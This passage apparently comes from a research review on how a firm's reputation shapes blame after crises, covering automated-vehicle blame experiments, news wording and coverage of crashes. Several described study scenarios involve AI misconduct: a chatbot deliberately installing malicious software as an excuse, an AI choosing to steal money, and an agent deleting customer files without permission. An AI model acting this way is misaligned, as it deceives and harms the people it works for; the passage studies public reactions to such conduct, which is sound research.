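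Kim's analysis suggests that reputation affected blame mainly by changing beliefs about the cause. However, students gave all these ratings in the same questionnaire, so the results are also compatible with Alicke's view that people sometimes blame first and then adjust their view of the cause to fit.

### Why a bad reputation sticks

Kim's experiment had no company with a neutral reputation, so it cannot show whether a good reputation reduced blame or a bad one increased it. Coombs and Sherry Holladay had included a neutral company in an earlier experiment about an industrial accident at an invented truck manufacturer. Some participants read that the plant was a good place to work and a major donor to a local charity. Others read that it was a poor employer and gave nothing, and a third group learned nothing about its past. Compared with no description, the bad one made people hold the company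 more responsible for the accident, but the good one did not make them hold it less responsible. Coombs and Holladay called this the Velcro effect, because a bad history makes further blame stick to a company.

Jill Klein and Niraj Dawar found the same asymmetry in 2004, in an experiment about an invented company with a harmful product. Participants who had read about the company's irresponsible behaviour blamed it more for the defect, but favourable information about its social responsibility did not reduce blame.

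People also seem to expect that they would be more lenient toward companies with good reputations. In a 2010 survey by the Reputation Institute, a consulting firm, Americans rated how willing they would be to give large companies the benefit of the doubt in a crisis. For the ten companies with the best reputations, 3% of respondents chose one of the two least willing answers on a seven-point scale, compared with 6% for ten companies in the middle of the ranking and 37% for the bottom ten. By this measure, a middling reputation protected a company almost as well as an excellent one, although respondents were only predicting how they would react.

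Some of the Velcro effect may be good reasoning. A firm that treats its workers badly may well neglect their safety, so a bad reputation as an employer is some evidence that the firm was at fault for an accident at its plant. Failing to give to charity is hardly any evidence of fault. Coombs and Holladay included both in one description, so it is unclear which one participants were reacting to.

A history of similar incidents is more clearly relevant. Lee and Kim analysed answers from 235 American students who read about a fictional online retailer where a server fault had exposed the personal data of a million customers. Some students read that the company had suffered significant data leaks before, and others that it had suffered only a minor one. Those who read about the significant leaks blamed the company more (5.5 against 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, a difference of about half a standard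 deviation). They also thought the cause was more internal to the company (5.2 against 4.9) and more likely to last (4.7 against 4.2).

The story told every student that a server had failed, but the company's history could change what they thought lay behind the failure. It is reasonable to suspect poor maintenance when a company's systems fail repeatedly. However, blame increased more than the belief that the cause was internal did, so students may also have been less forgiving of a repeated failure.

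Lee and Kim point out, however, that Coombs found no relationship in 2004 between a firm's crisis history and how responsible people held it for a recall caused by a technical error. In their own experiment, Lee and Kim also asked some students to imagine that their personal data had leaked. The retailer's history had a greater effect on whether these students thought the cause was internal than it had among the other students. Lee and Kim had predicted the opposite, and this was the only significant result among ten such tests, so it could easily be due to chance.

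### Forgiving a firm and doubting its guilt

The halo effect could work as a shield, so that people who learn the firm was responsible do not think much worse of it. It could instead affect what people think happened, by earning the firm the benefit of the doubt so that they assign it less responsibility while the cause is unclear.

In 2006, Coombs and Holladay tested both with invented accidents at two real companies, Disney and Wal-Mart. For the Wal-Mart experiment, they recruited only people who already had a favourable opinion of the company. All of them read that goods had fallen from a shelf in a Wal-Mart shop and injured several customers. In one version, an employee in the next aisle had knocked the goods off. In another, the shelf's manufacturer had made a faulty weld. In the third, the cause was still under investigation.

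Participants who did not know the cause held Wal-Mart about as responsible as those who knew that an employee was at fault, and more responsible than those who had read about the faulty weld. The same was true of participants who had rated Wal-Mart 6 or 7 out of 7 beforehand, so even they did not seem to give it the benefit of the doubt. Participants as a whole thought worse of Wal-Mart when the employee was at fault than when the weld was, but those who had rated it 6 or 7 thought about equally well of it in both cases, so their high opinion did seem to shield its reputation.

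The evidence for this shield is not very strong, because it rests on finding no significant difference in a smaller group of people, where a real difference is harder to detect. Even if the shield exists, it need not involve bias. Someone who has shopped happily at Wal-Mart for years has good reason not to change their mind about the company because of one clumsy employee.

Coombs and Holladay's finding on the benefit of the doubt matters more for ambiguous incidents, because some of their participants did not know the cause, whereas Kim's students knew whether an outsider or a dirty production line had contaminated the soup, and Lee and Kim's students knew that a server had failed. But Coombs and Holladay's experiment had no participants who disliked Wal-Mart. Such people might have held it even more responsible when they did not know the cause. If so, its admirers were giving it some benefit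 of the doubt. People may also think that a shop is responsible for what is on its shelves until someone shows otherwise, whatever its reputation. To test this directly, the researchers would have had to include Wal-Mart's critics and ask everyone how likely each cause was.

In Klein and Dawar's experiment, a company's record on social responsibility did change how much people blamed it, but the difference came from the company with a bad record. Coombs and Holladay could not have observed this effect because they left out people with a low opinion of Wal-Mart. Both results are consistent with a bad reputation increasing blame and a good one doing little to reduce it. Kim cites a 2011 experiment by Grunwald and Hempelmann in which people held a company with a good reputation less responsible than one with a bad reputation. This comparison also cannot show that the good reputation helped,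 because the bad reputation alone could explain the difference.

More recent work by Tyler Page and Carolyn Lin supports the idea of a shield. In *A goodwill shield for crisis communication* (2025), they tested how people's view of a company's social responsibility affects its reputation after a crisis. According to UConn Today's *When Navigating a Timeline Full of Crises*, 406 online participants read about an invented drug company. In one version, the company had distributed COVID vaccines to poorly served communities. In another, there was contaminated groundwater around one of its sites, and in a third, it had done nothing notable. Everyone then read that the company had for decades sold baby powder containing cancer-causing ingredients.

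Participants who thought the company more socially responsible before the scandal thought it more virtuous afterwards and found the scandal less offensive. These judgments explained why they still had a higher opinion of the company. Page and Lin contrast this with a carryover effect, in which every firm loses the same amount of reputation in a crisis and a well-regarded firm has more left. They found no carryover effect, whereas Kim found that prior reputation had a strong direct effect on opinions after the crisis. These results may be compatible, because Kim did not measure virtue or offensiveness, and any influence through them would have looked like a direct effect.

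Neither result helps much with ambiguous incidents. Readers of Page and Lin's story had no reason to doubt that the company had sold the powder, and the study measured how offensive they found its conduct, not what they thought had caused the harm.

### When a good reputation backfires

Kim's story about the dirty production line is a fair test of expectancy violation because the students knew the company was at fault. Contrary to the theory, they blamed the socially responsible company less than the irresponsible one, with average ratings of 5.6 and 6.5. In Page and Lin's experiment, goodwill helped a company even though it had endangered its customers' health.

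A good reputation may backfire only when the crisis contradicts the quality a firm was known for. Sohn and Lariscy's *A "Buffer" or "Boomerang?"* examines this possibility by distinguishing reputations for ability from reputations for social responsibility in different kinds of crisis. It draws on expectancy violation and on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when new information conflicts with their beliefs. Someone who admires a carmaker's engineering might feel let down on learning that its software had driven a car into a wall, or might avoid the discomfort by deciding that the fault was trivial.

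Kim's experiment offers some evidence that the match between reputation and crisis matters. After the poisoning, students who had read about the company's excellent products lowered their opinion of those products more than students who had read about its philanthropy. Contaminated soup contradicts a reputation for quality more directly than a reputation for philanthropy. But the larger drop doesn't have to mean that the students felt betrayed. A bad product is also better evidence about a company's products than about its generosity, so sensible reasoning would also produce a larger drop.

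Evidence from real companies suggests that a good reputation does not guarantee a quick recovery. The University of Kansas' *Corporations with strong reputations don't recover as quickly from PR crises* (2018) describes Matt Tidwell's study of a handful of well-regarded companies that had gone through a crisis. About half did not regain their former reputation, and the others took about two years on average. The study did not include poorly regarded companies, which might have taken even longer, so it does not show that a good reputation was useless. Coombs told practitioners that positive reputations were of "limited value (no real halo)".

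Some kinds of backfire may take longer to appear than an experiment lasts. Kim's questionnaire took about 15 minutes, and participants in these studies typically read about a crisis only once. After a real incident, a firm may deny responsibility on the first day and an investigator may contradict it a year later. Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016), in *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication*, criticize studies of denial that leave out later findings about responsibility. A trusted firm's denial might persuade more people at first, then anger more of them once an investigation shows it was false. Researchers could detect this only by measuring opinions before and after the finding.

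### Blaming the company or its industry

People may also judge a company by what has happened to its competitors. Lee and Kim expected that frequent data leaks at other online retailers would make students blame Anderson & Smith more. Instead, the students rated its blame at 5.0 out of 7 when major leaks were common in the industry, compared with 5.4 when the industry had suffered only minor ones. They also thought the company had less control over the cause when major leaks were common. This fits Kelley's view that people look for an outside cause when many others have the same problem. But the students' opinion of the company was no higher.

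Whether a company benefits in this way may depend on its own reputation. Lei, Dawar and Canlı (2012), in *Base-rate information in consumer attributions of product-harm crises*, studied how people use the base rate, meaning how common such crises are in an industry. People blamed a well-regarded brand less if crises were common and they learned that this one was similar to the others, which the researchers call discounting. If people learned nothing about similarity, they blamed the brand less when crises were rare, apparently because they treated the crisis as an exception, which the researchers call subtyping. For brands with a poor reputation, neither the base rate nor the similarity affected blame.

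Ignoring the base rate for a disliked brand looks like a mistake, since a problem that rivals share points to a common cause whatever people think of the brand. The mistake would be less clear if people already blamed the brand so much that their ratings could hardly change. Lei and colleagues also found that people who discounted a brand's first crisis tended to discount its second, but people who treated the first as an exception were unlikely to do so again. Users might similarly accept one strange failure from a well-regarded AI developer as a fluke, but not two.

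The age of earlier crises may also matter. *No organization is an island* (Hua, Wu and Niu, 2026) studied crises that spread from one organisation to others. It found that people assigned less responsibility and felt less negative when a crisis was further in the past, and that organisations with similar histories may benefit when blame spreads across an industry. Giving less weight to old incidents is often sensible, since a company may have replaced its managers or its product, but it is less sensible if the fault remains.

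Chang and Rim's two experiments show the effect in the opposite direction, from a company to its industry. In each, 209 participants read about BrightMingle, a fictional maker of solar panels. In one experiment, the company was accused of advertising 32% efficiency for panels that achieved only 13%. In the other, the efficiency of its newest panels had dropped from 32% to 12% within a year. Some participants had first read that BrightMingle had a history of such problems, and others that the problems were common throughout the industry. Participants then rated the cause from 1 (specific to the company) to 7 (a problem with the whole industry).

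BrightMingle's bad history moved the average answer about the problem's cause towards the company by 0.7 points in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second. Learning that the problem was common moved it towards the industry by 0.6 and 1.5 points. The more participants attributed the problem to the industry, the more they expected other companies to have it too and the less they trusted those companies. Because the company and the industry were opposite ends of one scale, participants could not answer that both were at fault. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a bad history made people think worse of BrightMingle or only better of its competitors.

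In this way, a company's bad record could protect other firms that deserve suspicion. If the wall crash came from a faulty sensor that several manufacturers had bought from the same supplier, people might attribute the crash to the first manufacturer's history and never ask about the others' cars.

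## Experiments on AI and automated-vehicle failures

None of the companies in those experiments sold a product that could act by itself. When software can steer a car or delete a file, people can blame the software as well as the person using it and the firm that built it. Most experiments on how people assign blame in these cases concern cars and name no manufacturer. They show how people blame a developer they know nothing about, which is the baseline for measuring any effect of reputation.

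### Machine or driver

In experiments led by Awad and Levine (2020), Americans read about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. The first drove, and the second watched and could take over. Either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the first driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian, so only the second made a mistake. In others, the first drove towards the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both made mistakes.

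When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed a person and a machine about equally. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) reported average blame ratings of 87 out of 100 for a person who swerved and 84 for a machine in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the work. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more. A person supervising a machine averaged 73 and the machine 57, whereas two machines making the same mistakes averaged 68 each. Participants had rated people and machines as equally competent, so a low opinion of the driver's ability does not explain the gap.

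In the wall crash, too, software was driving and a person was supervising. These results suggest that the driver would take more of the blame if the software opened the throttle and the driver failed to brake. But the gap varied widely between experiments, from about 17 points in the first two to 11 in another and less than 3 in the largest, which had 2,000 participants. The averages also combine ratings of cause and blame, because Awad and colleagues found no significant difference between them.

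Peng Liu and colleagues at Tianjin University seem to have found the opposite. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants who read about crashes of cars with driver assistance assigned more blame, and thought the victim deserved more compensation, when the automation had caused the crash than when the driver had. Each crash had a single culprit, so the results differ from Awad and Levine's finding about single mistakes but do not contradict their finding about shared mistakes. The wording of the stories may explain the difference. Liu's stories called the machine's failure a "malfunction" and the driver's "inattentiveness", as Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*. Participants may have blamed the driver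 less because most drivers have been inattentive at some time, whereas a malfunction sounds like a defective product.

Zhang and colleagues, at Cardiff University, avoided this problem by describing the same conduct for both kinds of driver. They gave 206 British participants six traffic scenarios in which either a person or an automated system was in full control. In one, a child ran out from between parked cars and the vehicle swerved into one of the cars. Participants blamed the automated system more in five scenarios, but only after a collision, not a near miss. In the sixth, pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus, and participants blamed the human driver more.

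The researchers suspected that people expect machines to react faster but humans to anticipate trouble. A second experiment with 200 participants tested this by varying how much warning the driver had. Before stepping into the road, a pedestrian was either facing it and looking both ways or facing away from it. Participants tended to blame the human more when there was a clear warning and the machine more when there was not, although the effect was small. In a separate paper, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado also found that the difficulty of a situation affects how much people blame either kind of driver.

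If people blame a machine for failing at what they think machines do well, a developer's reputation for capability could increase the blame it receives. A firm famous for fast, precise software might get more blame for a slow reaction than an unknown firm would. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, since they told all participants that the driver or system had an "impeccable safety record".

The researchers asked participants beforehand how much they trusted automated vehicles. Their answers strongly predicted trust in the system after the incident, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.62, but were almost unrelated to blame. The researchers suggest that the scenarios may have made fault too clear for earlier attitudes to matter. The experiment could also have missed a weak relationship, because with 103 people judging automated systems, a correlation below about 0.19 would not have been statistically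 significant.

### When the crash report is inconclusive

Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, studied a more ambiguous incident. They gave 2,647 participants a deliberately inconclusive description of a crash in which a taxi driver or a self-driving car collided with another car at a busy junction and injured its driver. Participants rated how much they blamed the taxi driver or the self-driving car. They then learned five things about that driver or car: whether it had meant to hit the other car, had wanted a crash, could have foreseen one, was good at driving, and had tried to avoid the collision. The researchers chose each answer at random. Participants then rated blame again.

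At first, participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more, 64 to 60 out of 100. The difference disappeared after they learned the five facts. We would expect this if people rely on general beliefs about machines when evidence is missing, and rely on them less as they learn more.

The experiment is weaker evidence for that idea than it looks. Everyone read the inconclusive account first and then learned more, instead of being randomly assigned to a clear or an unclear account, so the change could also come from judging the same crash repeatedly. The added facts mainly concerned the driver's state of mind, skill and effort, and did not settle what had gone wrong on the road. Average blame rose from 62 to 73 even though each fact was as likely to be present as absent, so the extra information did not simply make people more cautious.

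One of the five facts, that the driver or car was bad at driving, resembles a capability reputation. Participants who read it assigned 4.6 points more blame to the driver or car. The researchers had expected less blame, because people usually blame someone less for an outcome they could not have prevented. They suggest that participants took the statement as a description of general skill, which would explain the result, since a bad driver is more likely to have made a mistake. People might reason the same way about a company known for poor software.

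The table compares the driving experiments. Much of the difference in their results comes from what participants knew and whether one driver or two could have prevented the crash.

| Study | Who controlled the car | What participants read | Who took more blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and Levine | Person and machine together | One of them made a mistake | About equal |
| Awad and Levine | Person and machine together | Both made mistakes | Person |
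| Liu's experiments, from the Society for Risk Analysis | Person and machine together | The machine malfunctioned or the person was inattentive | Machine |
| Zhang and colleagues | Person or machine | A hazard appeared with little warning | Machine |
| Zhang and colleagues | Person or machine | There were clear signs of the hazard | Person |
| Stojilović and colleagues | Person or machine | An inconclusive account | Machine, slightly |
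| Stojilović and colleagues | Person or machine | The same account and five facts | About equal |

### The people behind the machine

People can blame a machine and still blame its makers. Stojilović and colleagues also asked how much blame others connected with the crash deserved, using separate scales so the ratings did not have to add up to 100. The taxi company averaged 68 if the car drove itself and 35 if it employed a human driver. The self-driving car's manufacturer averaged 66 and its programmer 71, while the human driver's instructor averaged 21. Even the injured driver got slightly more blame after a collision with a self-driving car (26) than with a human-driven one (21).

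Participants gave these high ratings even though they were slightly less confident that the self-driving car had caused the crash than they were about the taxi driver (66 versus 68), and more inclined to think that the other car had caused it. An unnamed manufacturer can therefore attract a lot of blame even if it has no bad reputation and people aren't certain that its product was the cause.

The developer's share also depends on how a story describes the AI system. Carro and Lagnado ran a version of their bank-hacking story in which the user asked only for money and the AI system chose to steal it. Participants blamed the AI (78) more than the user (45). In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user did nothing different. A news report that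 describes an AI agent's parts in detail might therefore lead readers to blame the user less.

Carro and Lagnado also compared two developers, one that found the danger in testing and released the system anyway, and one that never ran the tests. Participants judged the two similarly on both cause and blame. The user's instructions also differed between the stories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the developer's conduct. The developers differed only in conduct that contributed to the incident, not in reputation.

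Some behaviour by a machine may lead people to blame its makers. In a hiring experiment reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants blamed an AI system's developer and user more if the system gave a discriminatory explanation for its decision. They did not blame the system itself more. When people cannot blame the AI at all, they have to place its share of the blame elsewhere. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines this with mock jurors.

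### Brands and advertising

Most research on what people think of named carmakers is about buying their cars. In The Conversation, marketing researchers described three studies they ran in early 2021 with 1,157 Americans. In the first, people who identified strongly with a brand saw less risk in its self-driving cars, whether the brand was Tesla, BMW, Mazda, Ford or Toyota. In the second, the brand reduced perceived risk four times as much for Tesla as for Ford.

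The third study varied reputation directly. Half of the 575 respondents read a single line saying that Toyota ranked second on an invented *Forbes* list of innovative car brands, and the other half read that it ranked sixth. Those who saw the lower ranking thought Toyota's self-driving cars were riskier and were less willing to buy one.

But judging how risky a car is before a crash differs from judging who is to blame after one. Someone who thinks a brand's cars rarely crash, perhaps because its drivers are careful, may still believe that software causes most of the crashes that do happen. The ranking also concerned innovation, which some people might associate with untested technology as well as competence.

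In *What would I see in court?*, Stewart and Gallegos (2025) asked 403 Americans who was most to blame in four scenarios where a self-driving car misread a road sign or chose the wrong one and the driver failed to notice. Two scenarios ended in a collision caused by a vandalised sign. In the other two, the driver got a speeding ticket, in one case because the car had read a damaged 65 mph sign as 85. Respondents could choose the driver, the manufacturer or whoever maintained the sign.

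In the survey in Stewart's (2026) dissertation, *Acceptance of Self-Driving Vehicles in the United States*, most respondents blamed the driver first. Stewart then asked how their view of the manufacturer would change if its commercials had said that drivers could do other things and did not need to watch the road. In three of the four scenarios, more than half said they would blame the manufacturer more.

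This is evidence about advertising rather than reputation in general. A commercial that tells drivers not to watch the road may cause a driver to look away, so blaming the manufacturer more could be reasonable. Respondents also knew that the car had misread the sign, so the commercial could change how much they faulted the manufacturer but not whether they thought the software had failed.

The question was also hypothetical, and everyone answered it after making a first choice. Asking people how a misleading commercial would change their opinion may make them feel that they should change it. A stronger test would show the commercial to half the respondents before they read about the crash and compare their answers with the other half's.

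In another experiment in Stewart's dissertation, people overseeing an automated system noticed an average of only 15% of the errors that the researchers had introduced. Respondents who blame a driver for not noticing that the car misread a sign may therefore be expecting something that few people can do. How the researchers described the system's abilities made no difference to how well people supervised it, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that promises of greater ability make drivers less watchful. But a short description in an experiment is a much weaker influence than years of advertising and experience with a car.

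### Errors by algorithms and opinions of other AI systems

Firms that use AI might have a reason to let it take the blame. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on harm caused by brands, which found that consumers responded less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had. People saw the algorithm as less able to think and act for itself, and so less responsible for the harm.

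This may not conflict with the much higher blame that Stojilović and colleagues found for a company with a self-driving taxi, because one study measured responses to a brand and the other measured blame. Kim's soup experiment showed that people's opinion of a company can change a lot while blame hardly changes. The taxi company also chose to replace the driver with a machine, and people may judge that decision separately.

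People's leniency towards algorithms may not extend to the products of AI developers. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that people were less lenient when the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, or did a subjective or interactive task. All four are usually true of a chatbot. If people are lenient because an algorithm seems mindless, they should be less lenient towards one that converses and gives reasons.

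An AI system's conduct can also affect what people think of other AI systems. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) told 720 Americans about a chatbot or human assistant at a workplace. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the other, it installed ordinary software. Participants who read about the malicious chatbot rated chatbot assistants in general as more likely to act immorally (3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7) than those who read about the ordinary one (2.7). The malicious human assistant had a similar effect on ratings of human assistants in general, which rose from 2.7 to 3.5.

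A second experiment with 684 participants named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans instead of only assistants. Ezal's misconduct still made people think worse of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but not of humans in general when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people think AIs are more alike than humans are.

A developer could therefore get part of its reputation from incidents at other firms. If one company's agent deletes files, people may expect the same of a competitor's agent with a clean record. That expectation is partly reasonable if the two companies train their models in similar ways. But neither experiment named a developer, so they cannot show whether people generalise more readily between products of the same firm than between products of different firms. The experiments also measured how people expected AIs to behave, not whom people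 would blame for a later, ambiguous incident.

In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) showed 58 Americans a newspaper report about a service company's chatbot failure. The report gave arguments for blaming the company, its customers, the chatbot and the developer, and readers reached no clear consensus on who was responsible. Reputation could affect whom people blame when responsibility is this unclear, but the study did not vary the company's reputation.

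*Attributional Ambiguity in AI-Mediated Harm* (2026), from Hong Kong Baptist University, surveyed 705 people about harms such as discrimination by a company's AI system. Views of the company's intentions, accountability and negligence predicted anger and empathy, which in turn predicted whether people would forgive the company and whether they wanted regulators to intervene. The researchers conclude that people can want both to repair their relationship with the company and to have stricter rules for AI. A well-liked developer might therefore be forgiven after an ambiguous incident without reducing demand for regulation of its industry. The survey shows how these judgments are related, but it cannot show that having less evidence about the cause would change them.

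### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied an AI developer's reputation and then measured what people thought had caused an incident. The automated-vehicle experiments do not name a developer, the brand studies do not include a crash, and the experiments on situational crisis communication theory (SCCT) and the halo effect use companies that do not make AI.

The missing experiment would need six groups. Participants would read that an invented developer had a good, neutral or bad reputation, and then see either clear or unclear evidence about the same incident, such as an AI agent deleting a firm's customer files. In the unclear version, the employee using the agent says it acted without permission, and the developer says the employee approved the deletion. In the clear version, participants also see a reliable log of what the employee typed. The researchers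 would know the true cause if they produced the incident themselves by running an agent on a test system, which is much easier with software than with cars.

Participants should say how likely each candidate is to be the main cause, before and after reading the statements, and rate blame separately. Their answers would show whether reputation changes attribution and whether people count reputation twice. One version of the experiment should vary the developer's reputation for capability and another its reputation for character, because the evidence includes the developer's own statement.

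Lee and Kim found that a history of data leaks raised blame for a retailer by about half a standard deviation. If reputation had an effect of that size on blame for unclear incidents, an experiment with about 63 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Showing that reputation matters most when the evidence is unclear would take many more people. If the effect were half as large for clear incidents, detecting the difference would take about 500 people in each group, or 3,000 in all. Stojilović and colleagues recruited almost that many, so the experiment is feasible.

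To test participants' accuracy, the researchers would need many incidents instead of one. Suppose the software causes 40% of the badly regarded developer's incidents and 10% of the well-regarded developer's, as in the earlier example of firms A and B, and the evidence is uninformative. The researchers could score each participant by the average squared difference between the probability they gave that the software was the cause and the truth (1 if it was, 0 if it was not), with lower scores being better.

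| How participants use reputation | Probability for the bad and good developers | Average error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use it once | 40% and 10% | 0.165 |
| Ignore it | 25% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Count it twice | 67% and 4% | 0.203 |
| Use it once, but the reputations are the wrong way round | 10% and 40% | 0.255 |

People who use an accurate reputation correctly do better than those who ignore it, while people who count it twice do worse than both. People make the largest error when they reason carefully from a false reputation. The researchers would therefore have to decide how closely the developers' reputations match their records. To learn whether reputation misleads people outside the laboratory, they would have to base that decision on data about real firms.

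## Studies of news coverage, public reaction and AI-written accounts

Most people learn about an incident from a news report, a social media post or an AI system's summary. Any of these can suggest who is to blame before readers consider their own opinion of the developer. The clearest evidence that wording affects blame comes from reports of ordinary car crashes. It is much harder to establish whether journalists treat similar incidents differently depending on the firm involved.

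### How wording shifts blame

Ralph, Iacobucci and colleagues (2019), in *Editorial Patterns in Bicyclist and Pedestrian Crash Reporting*, examined 200 American local news reports from February and March 2018, half about pedestrians hit by cars and half about cyclists. Of the 416 sentences that described the crashes, about a third did not mention who or what had hit the victim, as in "a pedestrian was hit". Of those that did, 74% still made the pedestrian or cyclist the focus, as in "a pedestrian was hit by a car". When a sentence mentioned either the driver or the vehicle, it mentioned the vehicle 81% of the time. The driver did not appear in 27% of articles.

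A third of the articles also implied that the victim could have avoided the crash, for example by using a crosswalk or wearing brighter clothes. No article that faulted a pedestrian for crossing outside a crosswalk gave the distance to the nearest one, and none of the 200 quoted a traffic engineer or planner. Ralph and colleagues suggest that reporters on short deadlines rely on the police, who avoid implicating drivers they have not charged. They also cite Connor and Wesolowski's earlier study of newspapers in four Midwestern cities, which found that articles almost always assigned blame, whether or not an investigation was complete.

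Ralph and colleagues did not establish who caused each crash, so these figures show what reporters emphasised but not whether they were wrong. Two of the figures are also less reliable than the rest. When all four researchers classified the same 24 articles, they often disagreed about which sentences left out the driver and vehicle and which remarks implied that the victim could have avoided the crash.

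For *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019), Goddard, Ralph and colleagues randomly assigned 999 people to read one of three reports of the same fatal crash. The first was headlined "Pedestrian struck and killed on east side", and the second "Driver hits, kills pedestrian on east side". The third also focused on the driver but added that three pedestrians had died on that stretch of road, which had fast traffic and few streetlights.

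According to *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2020), a summary of the research, the driver-focused report reduced blame for the victim by 30%. Grammar may not explain the whole reduction, because the driver-focused report also left out the other report's mention of the man's dark clothing, which readers could have held against him.

Von Schneidemesser and Caviola's German version of the experiment, in *Language Matters*, largely avoided this problem because its first two reports contained essentially the same facts and differed mainly in wording. The 1,537 participants divided responsibility for the crash between the driver, the pedestrian and anything else they thought relevant.

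| Version of the report | Driver | Pedestrian | Other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Usual newspaper wording | 43.5% | 48.9% | 7.5% |
| Driver-focused wording | 48.1% | 44.4% | 7.5% |
| Driver-focused wording with context | 54.8% | 33.2% | 12.0% |

Changing only the wording moved about 4.5 percentage points of responsibility from the pedestrian to the driver. The driver, rather than the pedestrian, then had the larger share, but the pedestrian's share fell by only 9%, compared with 30% in the American experiment.

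Adding context had a larger effect. The third report said that cars repeatedly hit pedestrians on that street, that drivers there often broke the speed limit and that there was no crossing. It also said the man was walking between a bus stop and a pharmacy, whereas the earlier versions had said he was in the road for unknown reasons, and it left out the claim that the driver had overlooked him. The pedestrian's share of the blame fell by another 11 points. Of those who read this report, 49% thought that a driver found responsible should lose their licence, compared with 30% of those who read the usual wording.

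A paragraph about a developer's earlier accidents could affect readers in a similar way, because it also describes the developer's record. Some of the effect would be reasonable, since a relevant record is evidence about the cause of the new incident. But a reporter who includes such a paragraph for one firm and omits it for another can lead readers to judge similar incidents differently, even if every sentence is true.

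Automated vehicles also complicate the advice to name the driver. Hannigan (2021), in *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes*, writes that describing the car as hitting someone has no place in crash reporting until self-driving cars are available. For a driverless taxi, "the car hit a pedestrian" is accurate. For a car with driver assistance, a headline such as "Tesla hits pedestrian" leaves out the person who was supposed to be supervising and names the manufacturer instead. Neither experiment named a manufacturer, so they don't show how much this matters.

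### Coverage of automated vehicles

Accidents seem to change how journalists write about automated driving. Between May 2017 and October 2018, five German newspapers and news sites, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Spiegel Online*, published 359 articles on the subject, with more in months when there were prominent accidents. In the two weeks after an accident, headlines were more negative than usual. The articles were also more negative, to a lesser extent, and contained slightly more technical detail. The balance of arguments for and against the technology did not change.

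Even so, 42% of the 359 articles did not indicate how automated the vehicles were. Readers could not tell from these articles whether a person was supposed to be supervising, which matters a great deal for blame. The results concern the technology as a whole, so they do not show whether an accident brought worse coverage for one firm than for another.

In two of those accidents, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian on 18 March 2018 and a Tesla was involved in a fatal crash five days later. Penmetsa and colleagues (2021) compared social media posts from before and after these crashes in *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*. This design can show how opinion of automated vehicles changed, but it is poorly suited to comparing the two firms, because anyone who posted after the second crash could have been reacting to either or both. The crashes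 also involved different technology, since Uber was testing automated driving and Tesla was selling driver assistance.

A team at the University of Tennessee studied coverage of a single company, collecting local news reports of 202 fatal crashes involving Teslas, 155 of them in the United States. In a presentation hosted by the University of North Carolina, *What Can We Learn from Fatal Automated Vehicle Crashes?*, King (2023) reported that the word "fire" appeared in 30% of cases and warned that heavy reporting of such details could harm people's view of Tesla's safety.

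The reporters may simply have been describing what happened. In a separate set of 71 fatal Tesla crashes, 26% involved a reported fire, compared with 3.3% of crashes of conventional vehicles in a federal dataset. If the Tesla cases came from the news, the 26% may be too high, because a crash is more likely to make the news when the car burns. The team did not look at any other manufacturer, so its results cannot show whether reporters are more likely to mention a fire when the car is a Tesla. King also did not report how often the articles blamed the driver, the car or the company.

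*Autonomous Vehicles. A media coverage analysis* (Damjanovski, Caielli and Reitis-Münstermann, 2026) is a larger review, published jointly by the European Commission and the European Parliament, of 2,921 articles from online media in the EU in 2024 and 2025. Tesla was the most frequently mentioned company, appearing in 10.1% of articles. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, appeared in 6.0%, Google in 3.1% and Volkswagen in 1.9%.

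The largest peaks in coverage followed product launches and business deals rather than accidents. The day after Musk presented Tesla's Cybercab, a planned driverless taxi, the media published 53 articles, compared with a daily average of fewer than five. An algorithm rated 47.3% of all articles as neutral, 38.2% as positive and 14.4% as negative. The negative articles tended to be about safety controversies, investigations and protests.

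Article counts by topic could support opposite conclusions about how the press treats Tesla. Among the ten most common topics, investigations and setbacks at Tesla made up 2.7% of all articles, while protests in Los Angeles against Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, made up 1.5%. But Tesla also had far more coverage of other kinds, so its investigations and setbacks made up 21% of the articles on Tesla topics in the top ten, while the protests made up 31% of those on Waymo topics. Neither comparison shows whether journalists would treat a Tesla crash more harshly than a similar Waymo crash.

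### Company statements and public comments

In *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, Testa, Ciacci and colleagues studied how Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, communicated after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown them into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the pedestrian as it tried to pull over. The researchers analysed 29 posts that Cruise published on X over the next nine months, and 433 public comments on them.

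In its first posts, Cruise mainly blamed the other driver. Early commenters were divided. They blamed the automated car in 27% of their points, blamed humans in 20% and asked the company for more information in 18%. About 63% of all comments came on two days later that month, 24 and 27 October. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise made the full video of the crash available around that time.

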